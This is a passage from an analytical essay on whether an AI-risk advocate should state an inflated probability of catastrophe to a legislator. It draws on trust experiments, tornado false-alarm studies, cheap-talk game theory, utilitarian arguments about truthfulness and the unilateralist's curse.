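Survey experiments by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner are more favourable to confident exaggeration, at least in the short run. *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models* (Dolan, 2020) describes the experiments, which involved more than 6,000 Americans in May and June 2020. Messages that acknowledged uncertainty in COVID-19 projections persuaded people less than messages that presented a terrible outcome as inevitable. But participants trusted science less when they read that scientists had reversed a projection. Kriner concluded that presenting a terrible outcome as inevitable "can rally public support in the short term", but may do harm later as new data arrive.

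That warning applies only partly to extinction, because no new data will reverse the forecast the way a death toll can. The advocate might still have to lower her stated number if better evidence persuaded the whole field that the risk was small. She would then face the same reaction as an honest scientist who had overestimated the risk.

Kreps and Kriner also found that criticism did more damage when it came from an unexpected source. People's support for science fell when they read that some Democratic governors had questioned the models, but the same criticism from Republican governors had little negative effect. A quotation in which Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, played down the forecasts lowered support for using the models by 13%. The participants presumably expected Republicans to object, and so learned little from hearing it. Similarly, the legislator might dismiss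 an accusation of exaggeration from an AI company's lobbyist but take it very seriously from one of the advocate's own colleagues, who are also the people most likely to know her real estimate.

In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns tested whether giving an honest range protects a speaker when the news gets worse. On 22 December 2020 they asked 2,165 British residents about a hypothetical vaccine. Everyone in the main comparison saw the same central estimate of its safety or its effectiveness. Some saw only that figure, some also saw the range in which the truth probably lay, and others saw the range with an explanation of why nobody could be more exact. Later in the survey, participants read an update saying that the true result was at the bad end of the range.

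At first, seeing a range didn't reduce people's willingness to take the vaccine. Its only significant negative effect was that people rated the vaccine 0.16 points less safe on a seven-point scale when the range came with an explanation. The bad news then reduced willingness by an average of 0.14 points across the sample. On the effectiveness questions, people who had seen a range were significantly more willing to take the vaccine afterwards than those who had seen only the single estimate. The difference on the safety questions was similar but fell just short of significance. The range did much less to protect people's beliefs about how safe or effective the vaccine was.

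Stedtnitz and colleagues measured belief and intention but didn't test trust in the speaker. Their participants were also unusually keen on vaccines. Still, the experiment suggests what Fauci might have gained by giving his whole range. It offers less guidance about AI. In reviewing earlier work, Stedtnitz and colleagues note that people react worst to uncertainty when it comes from disagreement among experts, and that is the main kind of uncertainty about extinction. They also note that a numerical range tends to reduce trust less than a verbal admission of uncertainty. So the advocate would probably do better to say "between 4% and 7%, though some colleagues say far more" than "nobody really knows".

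A speaker can also exaggerate how uncertain something is. In 2025 the CDC, the American health agency, changed its public information on vaccines and autism. The older text stated clearly that there was no link, and the newer one emphasised that nobody could rule a link out. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes an online experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read one version or the other, or served as a control group. Those who read the newer text thought vaccines riskier, were less willing to have one, and trusted the health authority less.

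So the agency lost trust by sounding more worried than the evidence justified, even though the researchers didn't reveal any private belief that contradicted the text. Overstating a danger can therefore reduce trust even if the deception is never exposed. However, most scientists agree about vaccines and autism, and many participants probably knew it. Specialists' estimates of extinction risk range from practically zero to above 50%, so 20% wouldn't seem to the legislator to contradict expert opinion in the same way.

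*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports on a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those 265 people, about 91% complained that the communication was incomprehensible and about 61% that it left out key information. People don't reliably know why they hold their opinions, and some may have been looking for a respectable reason to refuse. But these respondents' doubts had spread from one vaccine to others, and a legislator who felt misled about AI might likewise stop trusting the advocate about anything.

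None of these experimenters told people that an expert had deliberately stated a number he didn't believe, which is what people would learn if the advocate were exposed. People probably wouldn't forgive that more easily than an honest reversal, but the size of the penalty is unknown, so the 20-point loss in the earlier calculation is a guess.

### Tornado warnings and behaviour

Lost trust matters to a consequentialist only if it changes what people do. Tornado warnings provide some evidence on whether it does, because forecasters issue many of them and, in the United States, about 75% are not followed by a tornado. This share is called the *false-alarm ratio*.

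Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado casualties from 1986 onwards in areas with different false-alarm ratios. A ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries, after controlling for other differences such as tornado strength and how much warning people had. The study measured casualties, which warnings are meant to prevent, but did not directly show that anyone ignored a siren.

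Later researchers often failed to find people ignoring warnings. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and matched their answers to their counties' records. The actual false-alarm ratio didn't predict whether people said they had taken protective action after a warning, and it didn't correlate with how common they thought false alarms were. About 30% of participants lived in counties where no recent warning had preceded an observed tornado, yet people in the region generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

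A record of false alarms may affect what people do even if they don't know the record. Lim and colleagues also discuss a survey of 804 residents by Trainor and others, in which the actual false-alarm ratio predicted what people did, even though it didn't predict what they thought the ratio was. In another study they cite, by Ripberger and others, both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service and made people less inclined to respond to future warnings. So some researchers have found an effect on trust, intentions or casualties, and others have found none on reported behaviour. The surveys depend on people's memories, and the casualty study doesn't show why people died. This evidence doesn't establish that one failed warning will destroy an advocate's credibility, or that she can issue as many as she likes without losing it.

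### An honest 10% that does not come true

Many people who warn about AI worry that if the next ten years pass safely, the public will say they cried wolf. That comparison confuses honest warnings that do not come true with lies. The boy in the fable knew there was no wolf. A weather forecaster has not lied if three out of four of her tornado warnings are false alarms, since she only claims that a tornado is likely enough for people to take shelter.

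Someone who honestly gives a 10% chance of catastrophe also gives a 90% chance that it won't happen, so her forecast hasn't failed if it doesn't. She might have been wrong to say 10%, but survival alone is very weak evidence of that, as it was for the legislator who had to choose between 5% and 20%. An advocate who says 20% while believing 5% has misreported her belief, whether or not the catastrophe happens.

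Listeners may not make this distinction, so even an honest advocate can lose credibility if the catastrophe doesn't happen. She would face that loss without lying, though a higher number may make it worse. She can reduce it by telling the legislator beforehand, "I think we will probably be fine, and a 5% chance that we won't is far too high." If he says ten years later that she was wrong, she can remind him of that sentence and show him the reasoning behind the number. An advocate who had lied would have to invent the reasoning or defend an estimate she never held.

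She can also make forecasts that can be checked against events. Suppose she names ten independent developments in AI and gives each a 20% chance of happening over the next year. The chance that none of them happens is about 11% if 20% is right, but about 60% if the right figure is 5%. A year with none would therefore give the legislator good reason to suspect that her estimates tend to be too high, which he could never learn by waiting to see whether humanity dies out. A good record would show him that her judgement deserves attention.

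Her record on the ten developments would tell him less about her honesty when she talks about extinction. An adviser who planned to lie about that risk later would also forecast the ten as accurately as she could, because she would need a good reputation to be believed on the one number that nobody can check. He can learn more from what she does when a true answer hurts her own cause. If she volunteers that a bill she supports will reduce the risk by less than its sponsors claim, she risks losing support that an enemy would prefer to keep. Even this isn't conclusive, since Sobel's enemy also makes sacrifices on small matters, but the more important the vote she risks by telling the truth, the harder it is to explain her honesty as preparation for a later lie.

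## What false numbers do to the trust that all speakers share

An exposed lie puts other speakers' credibility at risk along with the advocate's own. If the legislator learns that the advocate told him 20% while believing 5%, he may also start to doubt the next witness, who works for a different institute and has never lied to him. The advocate may never hear about the harm her lie did to that witness.

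### The epistemic commons

The *epistemic commons* is the stock of shared information and trust that all speakers and listeners draw on and none of them owns. The philosopher Sissela Bok gave an early version of the idea in *Lying* (1978), where she compared trust to air and water, which a whole community depends on and has to protect. She also described liars as free riders, because they rely on other people to keep telling the truth but reserve the right to lie themselves.

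In *Why It's OK to Speak Your Mind* (2021), Hrishikesh Joshi uses the term "epistemic commons" for the evidence, ideas and perspectives available to a community. Each of us knows things that others don't, so the community reasons well only if people share what they know. But someone who voices an unpopular opinion may lose friends or a promotion, while everyone shares the benefit of hearing it. People therefore stay silent too often, and the evidence they do share is one-sided. Joshi concludes that we have a duty to speak our minds.

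Someone who stays silent fails to add to the commons, whereas someone who misreports adds something false that listeners can't easily spot.

A shared resource is easily ruined when one person gets the benefit of overusing it and everybody shares the harm. In the ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 example, a herder who adds a cow to a common pasture keeps all the profit from it, but the other herders share the damage to the grass. Suppose ten advocates share a legislator's trust, and all believe that the probability of catastrophe is 10%. Five of them say so and the other five say 30%. The legislator knows that about half of all advocates exaggerate but can't tell which, so he halves every number. He then takes the exaggerators to believe 15%, a gain of five points over their real estimate, and the honest advocates to believe 5%, a loss of five points.

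False numbers can also make honest speakers' estimates wrong, even when nobody detects a lie and trust stays intact. Suppose eleven specialists each think that their own evidence points to 5%, but four of them say 20%. One of the honest specialists hears an average of 11% from her ten colleagues. If she gives her own reading a quarter of the weight and theirs the rest, she will sincerely report 9.5%. The four exaggerators may then take her higher estimate as a sign that they were right to be worried.

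### Many tiny harms

Unlike a selfish herder, an act consequentialist counts every effect of her lie, including any harm to other people's credibility. But the harm from a single lie may seem too small to matter. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout *Singer, “Is Act-Utilitarianism Self-Defeating?”* raises this worry about promises. One broken promise does so little to undermine the practice of promising that many other considerations could easily outweigh that harm.

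Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it is a mistake to ignore such small effects. He imagined a thousand torturers who each used to cause one victim severe pain by turning up the current on a machine a thousand times. Now each torturer instead presses a button that turns up the current once on every victim's machine. No victim can feel the difference any one torturer makes, but by the end of the day the victims are all in as much pain as before. It would be absurd to say that none of the torturers now does anything wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because of its tiny effects on many people, or because it is one of a set of acts that together do great harm.

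On the earlier figures, one witness's best honest testimony is expected to save 120,000 lives, and the advocate's well-hidden lie 60,000 more. Suppose her lie makes other people's honest testimony one part in a thousand less effective on average, after allowing for the chance that nobody finds out. Each later witness then saves 120 fewer lives, so 500 witnesses are enough to cancel the gain, and with 1,000 the lie causes a net loss of 60,000 lives. Nobody knows the real size of the effect, and it could be much smaller than one part in a thousand.

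Legislators might lose trust all at once, for example by ignoring nineteen scandals and then refusing to listen after the twentieth. If the advocate has no idea how many have already happened, there is about a one in twenty chance that hers will be the twentieth, so she should count a twentieth of the total damage against her lie. This doesn't apply if she knows that trust has already collapsed, because one more lie then does little further harm.

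In that situation, each advocate might correctly calculate that honesty would be wasted, even though all would do better if they became honest together. In *Doing Our "Best"?*, Hayward (2023) argues that strict act utilitarians can miss such better outcomes, because what moral people think they ought to do partly determines what they will do, and therefore what options everyone else has. In *Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Torbjörn Tännsjö defends act utilitarianism and argues that if everyone conforms to it, the best outcome is guaranteed, provided we take proper account of what people do collectively as well as individually. The two philosophers disagree about what the theory implies for a group, but neither gives an individual an excuse to ignore small effects.

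The advocate is still likely to leave out the harm to other speakers. If a legislator disbelieves an honest witness three years later, nobody can trace this to her lie, so she never learns that she underestimated the damage. She can't measure an effect of one part in a thousand and may be tempted to treat it as zero, although she can't measure the 60,000 lives either. She might welcome some of the damage, because the people who lose credibility include AI companies' lobbyists. But a legislator who has stopped trusting everyone also won't believe a lobbyist who correctly tells him that a bill would delay new medicines.

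### When listeners divide by three

If legislators know that advocates triple their numbers, they can divide by three and correctly infer that an advocate who says 30% believes 10%. But when an honest advocate says 10%, they will think she believes about 3.3%. That mistake can defeat a bill worth passing, as it did when a legislator took the witness's honest 20% for 8.75%.

Dividing by three works perfectly only if every speaker has tripled her credence. Suppose the legislator hears "30%" and knows only that the speaker might have multiplied her credence by one, three or ten, so it could be 30%, 10% or 3%. Whatever he divides by, he will misunderstand some of the people who say "30%", and he loses information he would have kept if they had all exaggerated by the same factor.

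Exaggeration is also likely to grow. Once the legislator divides by three, an advocate who wants him to believe 20% has to say 60%. If other advocates do the same, he will start dividing by a larger number. To work out what he can still learn from their numbers, we need to consider his reasoning and theirs together.

### Crawford and Sobel on cheap talk

Economists use *cheap talk* to mean messages that cost nothing to send and nobody can check. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a well-informed speaker whose message influences a listener's decision that affects them both. They showed that the speaker in effect divides the possible truths into ranges and reveals only which range the truth is in.

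In the standard example, the truth $x$ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The speaker knows $x$, and the listener has to estimate it. The listener wants his estimate to be accurate, and loses the square of any error. The speaker wants his estimate to be too high by an amount $b$, called her *bias*, so she loses the square of the distance between his estimate and $x+b$. The listener knows her bias.

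Suppose she says "low" when the truth is below some boundary $c$ and "high" when it is above. On hearing "low", he knows only that the truth is between 0 and $c$, so his best estimate is the midpoint, $c/2$. On hearing "high", his best estimate is $(1+c)/2$. For her to keep using the messages this way, she must be indifferent between them when the truth is exactly $c$. Otherwise she would gain by sending the wrong message on one side of the boundary. At that point her preferred estimate is $c+b$, so it must be halfway between his two estimates:

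$$c+b=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c}{2}+\frac{1+c}{2}\right)=\frac{1+2c}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c=\frac{1}{2}-2b.$$

If her bias is 0.1, the boundary is 0.3, and he estimates 0.15 when she says "low" and 0.65 when she says "high". For example, when the truth is 0.25, she would like him to estimate 0.35. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she willingly says "low".

She can't convey anything more precise. The halfway point between his estimates for two neighbouring ranges is above their boundary by a quarter of the difference in the ranges' lengths. This gap must equal $b$, so each range has to be $4b$ longer than the one below it. With a bias of 0.1, two ranges of length 0.3 and 0.7 fit. Three ranges would have to be at least 0, 0.4 and 0.8 long, which adds up to more than 1. At a bias of 0.25 or more, there isn't room for even two, so the listener learns nothing from her.

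Her bias hurts both of them on average:

| What the speaker conveys, with a bias of 0.1 | Listener's average loss | Speaker's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| The exact truth | 0 | 0.010 |
| "Below 0.3" or "above 0.3" | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Nothing | 0.083 | 0.093 |

The listener allows for the speaker's bias, so his average estimate is 0.5 in every row and she never manages to raise it. She would be better off if she could bind herself to tell the exact truth. But he knows that without some way to do this, she would be tempted to exaggerate each time.

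Credences about extinction aren't spread evenly between 0 and 100%. If the legislator thinks an advocate's credence is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20%, all the figures shrink to a fifth of their size. An advocate who wants the legislator's estimate to be 2 percentage points too high can tell him only whether her credence is above or below 6%, and one who wants it to be at least 5 points too high can't tell him anything. Our advocate believes 5% and wants him to believe 20%, a gap of 15 points.

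This assumes that the legislator knows how far she wants to push him. If he thinks she is unbiased, he will believe her and the lie will work. The model also assumes her bias is the same whatever the truth is, whereas someone who wanted to quadruple every credence would have a larger bias at higher credences. So the exact boundary shouldn't be taken too seriously, but the legislator would discount what she says even if nobody had lied before, because he knows what she wants.

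### Why inflated numbers survive

In Crawford and Sobel's model the listener isn't fooled on average, so it is puzzling that people keep exaggerating. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) explains this by assuming that some listeners believe whatever they hear. One example is a financial analyst who recommends a share to the whole market, including investors who take the recommendation literally.

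Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of listeners who are credulous. The rest know how much the speaker inflates her numbers and work out the truth. If the speaker cares only about the average response, she chooses a number $m$ such that

$$(1-\alpha)x+\alpha m=x+b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m=x+\frac{b}{\alpha}.$$

Suppose a speaker believes the probability of a catastrophe is 5% and wants her audience to believe 6% on average. If half of them are credulous, she has to say 7%. If a quarter are, she has to say 9%, and if only a twentieth are, she has to say 25%. In the last case, the credulous listeners believe 25% and everyone else believes 5%, which averages 6%.

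A more sceptical public therefore leads the speaker to exaggerate more, and the people who still believe her end up further from the truth. The sceptics lose nothing, because they can work out her real estimate from the number she gives. But a credulous listener might abandon a career or decide not to have children because she told him the risk was 25%, when she believes it is 5%. She doesn't want him to believe 25%, but she accepts his overreaction because his belief raises the public's average estimate.

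Speakers can't inflate a probability past 100%, and many audiences stop taking the numbers seriously well before that. Kartik and colleagues assume that the reported quantity has no upper limit, and note that if it has one, listeners can recover the truth only up to some threshold below it. Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, finds that when there is a limit, nearly all speakers inflate, and those at the top of the scale send the same message. If everyone inflates, someone who believes 60% may sound the same as someone who believes 90%, so listeners learn least from the gravest warnings.

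Kartik and colleagues also apply their result to investment banks, whose analysts may recommend a company's shares in order to win its business. If all investors saw through this, the bias would only make the analysts less informative, and the banks would have their own reason to separate research from sales. But if some investors are credulous, a bank can profit from deceiving them, so regulators may have to impose the separation. An institute that works on AI could likewise keep the people who estimate risks apart from those who campaign. By the same reasoning, the institutes with the most trusting audiences have the least incentive to separate them.

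### Whether an inflated number is still a lie

If every advocate triples her numbers and every listener divides by three, an advocate who believes 10% and says "30%" arguably isn't misreporting. The earlier case of legislators who divide everything by four is similar.

In *Convention* (1969), which *Bibliography of the Writings of David Lewis* summarises, David Lewis explained languages in terms of conventions of truthfulness. English speakers could in principle have a convention that a stated risk means a third of the number given, and those who followed it would be speaking truthfully in a slightly odd version of English.

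But not all inflation is innocent in this way. In the model with credulous listeners, the speaker inflates her number because some people will take it literally, and without them she would have no reason to choose that figure. So when she says "30%" at a hearing, she can accurately inform the listeners who decode it while lying to those who don't.

Kartik and colleagues describe another version, in which every listener is sophisticated and the speaker dislikes lying more the further she departs from the truth. She still inflates her number, because her listeners expect it and would assume that even an honest number was inflated. In their worked example, the inflation stays below $b/k$, where $k$ measures how much she minds lying. The listeners work out the truth, so the inflated number deceives nobody.

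An honest speaker has the opposite problem, because when she says 10%, her listeners think she believes 3.3%. Bok discussed a similar problem with a US Army form on which senior officers rated their juniors. The scale ran from "outstanding" through "superior" and "excellent" down to "inadequate". Raters knew that anything below "outstanding" could wreck a career, so a rater who used the words in their ordinary sense might get a good officer discharged.

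An honest speaker who states her credence of 10% isn't misreporting, since she doesn't want anyone to misunderstand it. But if she is a consequentialist, she can't be satisfied with this when she knows the legislator will end up with the wrong belief. Saying 30% instead would mislead any newcomer who took it literally, so she needs to say 10% and add that she means it literally and that some of her colleagues inflate their figures.

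An exaggerator could say the same thing, so the honest speaker should also show how she arrived at 10%, which is harder to copy. She could also compare risks. If she says that AI is ten times as likely as a pandemic to cause extinction, her listeners will understand the comparison even if they think she triples all her numbers. This doesn't help if they suspect that she triples only the number for AI.

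### Hodgson's argument and Lewis's reply

D. H. Hodgson argued in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967) that people who knew each other to be perfect act utilitarians couldn't communicate at all. He wasn't relying on the familiar point that people miscalculate. His utilitarians make no mistakes and all want the best outcome for everyone. MIT OpenCourseWare sets out his argument in eleven steps, which come down to these:

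1. A perfect act utilitarian tells the truth only when doing so has the best consequences.
2. Telling the truth has the best consequences only if the listener has reason to expect the truth.
3. The listener has reason to expect it only if he thinks that the speaker believes he expects it.
4. Until he does expect it, the speaker has no reason to believe that he does.
5. So the speaker has no reason to tell the truth and the listener has no reason to believe her.

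Lewis replied to Hodgson in *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972). Lewis rejected consequentialism in ethics, as Nolan notes in *What Would Lewis Do?* (2021), so he wasn't defending his own moral theory. He imagined two utilitarians in separate rooms, each with a red button and a green one. The outcome is good if they press the same colour and bad otherwise. One sends the other a message saying that she pressed red. According to Hodgson's argument, the other has no reason to believe her.

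Lewis thought this was plainly wrong. According to his abstract on PhilArchive, Hodgson tacitly assumes that the utilitarians know only what he includes in his description of the example. But they might also know, as we do, that people usually tell the truth in such situations, and then truthfulness can sustain itself even among perfect utilitarians.

This shows that a society of utilitarians could stay truthful, but not how it could become truthful. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper argues that refuting Hodgson requires showing that practices like truth-telling could be established in an ideal utilitarian society. If we assume that people there already expect the truth, we take for granted what Hodgson denied.

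Peter Singer suggested how trust could get started. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so even if there is only a 50% chance that the listener will believe the speaker, the speaker has a better chance of guiding the listener by telling the truth. The handout includes the objection that some questions have only two possible answers, such as whether there is a late train on Monday. But the legislator who asks about extinction wants a number, and the advocate could give many false ones.

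People can also learn to trust each other. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, makes this point against Hodgson's related argument that a dictator known to be an act utilitarian couldn't deter crime. Hodgson reasoned that punishing one offender could do no good, because potential offenders would already have worked out that the dictator wouldn't punish them later. Regan answers that this assumes their expectations can't change. If punishing one offender makes others expect to be punished, it has good consequences, and an act utilitarian should do it. In the same way, an act utilitarian who tells the truth can give people a reason to believe her later.

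A speaker can much more easily lead people to expect honesty from her when they can find out whether she told the truth. If she says that a train leaves at ten, her listener can go to the station and check. If she honestly tells a legislator that the probability of extinction is 5%, he gets no later sign that this was her real credence, so her honesty does little to make him expect honesty next time. Hodgson's assumption that behaviour can't change expectations describes ordinary life poorly, but it is close to the truth for reports of this probability.

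In Crawford and Sobel's model, a speaker with no bias can tell the exact truth and the listener can believe her, and neither has a reason to change. But it is also stable for the listener to ignore her and for her to say anything. Lewis was therefore right that the first outcome is possible, and Hodgson was right that the speaker's and listener's utilitarianism alone doesn't guarantee it. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, describes Gauthier's view that individually rational people can coordinate in such cases by settling on an outcome that stands out. Telling the truth surely stands out more than any scheme of false answers.

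None of this helps our advocate, because she wants the legislator to have an inaccurate belief. If he knows that she is an act consequentialist and how she reasons about his vote, her bias alone stops him from learning anything from her number. She therefore has a worse problem than Hodgson's utilitarians, who could communicate once they trusted each other.

### Whether audiences already discount numbers about AI

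Prominent people have accused those who warn about AI of exaggerating for gain. In June 2025 Jensen Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Dario Amodei says about AI, and claimed that Amodei thinks AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied saying this and called it an outrageous lie. In September Amodei put the chance that things go really badly with AI at 25%. The next month David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to win regulation that would suit it. Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, about his fear of the technology. Clark called the attack perplexing. Amodei replied publicly that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the Californian safety law it had supported exempted smaller companies.

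Sacks and Huang were questioning Anthropic's motives. Neither showed that Amodei's credence was below 25%, and a company can profit from a warning that its chief executive sincerely believes. Hinton similarly questions the motives of people who dismiss the risk, saying they have money at stake. These exchanges show that some influential listeners regard numbers about AI as marketing or politics, but we can't tell from them how many legislators agree, or how much those who do discount the numbers.

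Surveys of trust in AI companies don't show whether people discount stated probabilities of catastrophe. In a Pew Research Center report from April 2025, more than half of American adults, and more than half of the AI experts surveyed, had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Someone who distrusts the companies might dismiss their warnings as advertising, or he might think AI is more dangerous because he doesn't trust the people building it.

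In experiments with about 10,800 participants, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people became more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading headlines about them (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). The participants evidently didn't discount the warnings completely. However, they read headlines rather than a probability from a speaker with a known interest, so they might still discount a number from an advocate or a chief executive quite heavily.

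None of this evidence shows that false numbers caused people to discount warnings about AI. To test that, researchers would need to compare people's trust in other speakers before and after they learned that somebody had misreported a probability. Listeners also have reason to be sceptical because specialists disagree and because speakers may have commercial or political motives. Crawford and Sobel's model shows that a listener who knows about a motive to exaggerate will discount even the numbers of people who have never exaggerated. The advocate therefore can't assume that earlier liars caused the legislator's doubts. But if he already suspects everyone who warns about AI, discovering that she believed 5% would give him an actual case to cite against the next honest witness.

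## Why the number of advocates matters

One advocate's lie harms honest witnesses if it leads the legislator to stop trusting everyone who warns about AI. Any of her colleagues could also decide to lie on their own, and the more colleagues she has, the more likely it is that someone will decide badly.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when several people share an aim, any one of them can take a step that affects them all, and each relies on her own judgement of whether the step would help. The person who acts will be the one who thinks most highly of the step, and she has probably overrated it.

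One of their examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century many people could have released some, but almost none lived in the wild. In 1859 a wealthy landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Economists already knew of a similar problem in auctions, the *winner's curse*. If bidders' estimates are accurate on average, the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value and will pay too much.

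Let $V$ be the true value of a false number to the cause that the advocates share. Each of $N$ advocates estimates $V$ with an independent error, and states the false number if her estimate is above zero. Suppose that $V$ is −1, so the lie does harm, and that the errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An advocate then mistakes the lie for a useful one only if her error is greater than 1, which has a probability $p$ of about 16%. The probability that at least one advocate makes this mistake is

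$$P = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

| Number of advocates | Chance that at least one tells the harmful lie |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 20 | 97% |

With twenty advocates, somebody will almost certainly tell the lie, although each of them had an 84% chance of correctly rejecting it.

None of these advocates is selfish, and none is biased, since each underestimates the lie's value as often as she overestimates it. But the underestimates don't cancel the overestimates, because an advocate who thinks the lie is even worse than it is stays honest, just as she would if she had judged it correctly. The group therefore acts on its highest estimate, which tends to be too high even when the average is accurate. If the lie were worth +1, the same arrangement would do no harm, because the chance that all four advocates in a group would wrongly reject it is less than one in a thousand.

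### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, which says that people in this situation should act alone less often, until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. They suggest three ways to do this.

The advocates could share their evidence and discuss it until they agree. This is often impractical, and well-informed people may still disagree afterwards.

An advocate who can't consult the others can allow for being the most optimistic. Her decision matters only if nobody else would tell the lie, so she should imagine that the others have all considered it and refused, and ask whether it still looks worthwhile. A sensible bidder reasons in the same way when she offers less than she thinks a painting is worth. Bostrom and colleagues work out how cautious people should be when the true values of possible initiatives average zero and have a standard deviation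 of 1, like the errors. With two people, each should act only if her estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. (The correction for one advocate's unreliability, discussed earlier, doesn't depend on how many others could act.)

The third remedy is to defer to the group about what to do while continuing to disagree about what is true. The slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest person decide would lift the curse, because her errors are no more likely to favour the lie than to count against it. More sensible options are to follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go. In 1974, for example, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could decide together whether it was safe, which they did at a conference the next year.

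The methods give different results for four advocates with the same errors as before. A useful lie appears in the comparison too, because an act consequentialist doesn't want a method that merely prevents everything:

| How the four decide | Chance they tell a lie worth −1 | Chance they tell a lie worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows her own estimate | 50% | Over 99% |
| Each acts only if her estimate is above 1 | 9% | 94% |
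| The tallest decides | 16% | 84% |
| At least three must be in favour | 1% | 88% |
| They share estimates and follow the average | 2% | 98% |

Sharing estimates does very well here, but the model leaves out the risk of exposure. To ask three colleagues whether she should say 20%, the advocate must tell them that she believes 5%, and any of them could later reveal this. She can avoid that risk by imagining how they would vote. She may imagine too many supporters, since people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, but the exercise still helps if she realises that she likes the idea of saying 20% more than most of her colleagues do.

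She could also follow the existing custom of not lying to legislators. If every advocate did so, nobody would tell the harmful lie, and they wouldn't have to consult each other or calculate a threshold. Bostrom and colleagues note that a rule consequentialist could treat norms against unilateral action as genuine moral principles, because few people can do the calculations that the second remedy requires.

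### Whether one false number is enough

The unilateralist's curse applies only when one person's act is enough to produce the effect. Releasing a few rabbits can be enough to populate a continent, but one false number may have little effect among hundreds of honest ones. If 199 advocates say 5% and one says 20%, a legislator who averages their answers arrives at 5.075%.

If journalists repeat the most extreme number they hear, a single advocate may be able to influence the news by giving a high one, even if none of her colleagues does the same. In September 2026, Axios reported that researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher", although the median in the AI Impacts survey was 5%.

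*Domesticating models*, a study of British press coverage of COVID-19 modelling, describes a more mixed pattern. In February 2020 a Telegraph correspondent argued that a reported death rate of 20% was much too high because China was testing only its most severe cases. But as government advisers refined their "Reasonable Worst Case", journalists became more interested in what an outbreak would do to Britain. So reporters sometimes challenge alarming figures as well as repeating them.

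One exposed lie might also discredit the whole movement, including its honest advocates. Suppose each lie has a 10% chance of exposure. An advocate working alone then has a 1.6% chance of misjudging the lie, telling it and being found out. With twenty advocates, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is 27%. That is about seventeen times the risk from a single advocate, though far below the 97% chance that somebody lies.

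In other cases the lies have separate effects. If twenty advocates each meet a different legislator in private, and nobody shares what was said, one advocate's lie doesn't replace another's. The total harm grows with the number of advocates, but each advocate still has only a 16% chance of telling a harmful lie. The number of colleagues therefore doesn't give an advocate a reason to distrust her own estimate, though she has plenty of other reasons to.

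### Shared mistakes and different aims

The figure of 97% assumes that the twenty advocates make independent mistakes. But they may all have been misled by the same poll into believing that legislators ignore any risk below 10%. If they all made the same error, the chance that at least one of them told the harmful lie would be 16%, however many advocates there were. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the chance for twenty advocates would be about 65%.

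Shared mistakes therefore weaken both the curse and its remedies. If everyone makes the same error, discussion won't reveal it, and a vote will be wrong just as often as a single advocate. In the 16% of cases in which anyone lied, all twenty advocates would lie. An advocate whose friends agree with her should ask whether they reached that view separately.

Errors can also lean in one direction. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas 2013), an earlier version of the paper, points out that general optimism would make even one person likely to act wrongly, which is a different problem from the curse. Pessimism can protect a group, but the protection shrinks as the group grows. Suppose the advocates dislike lying so much that each underestimates its value by 1 unit on average. A single advocate then has a 2% chance of wrongly favouring the harmful lie, but the chance that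 at least one of twenty does so is 37%.

Different aims are harder to deal with. An advocate who mainly wants donations for her institute might tell a lie that she knows will hurt the cause. Reminding her that she could be too optimistic won't stop her, because she hasn't misjudged anything. Advocates also learn less from each other's decisions when their aims differ. If someone with exactly the advocate's aims refuses to say 20%, that is evidence that the lie wouldn't help, but a refusal from a lobbyist who wants the bill to fail is no evidence about whether the lie would save lives.

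### An agreed lie needs everyone's silence

Although one advocate could start a lie in all these cases, one member can also end a lie that a group has agreed on. Bostrom and colleagues call this *spoiling* and treat it as the same problem in reverse. They illustrate it with the Norse god Baldr, whom the goddess of the underworld promised to release from death if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess did not weep, so he remained dead. A permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can likewise block a resolution alone.

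Suppose the advocate's institute decides that its staff should all say the probability of catastrophe is 20%, and twenty people know that the staff really believe it is about 5%. If each of the twenty has an independent 5% chance of speaking out before the vote, the chance that nobody does is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the plan has a 64% chance of failing.
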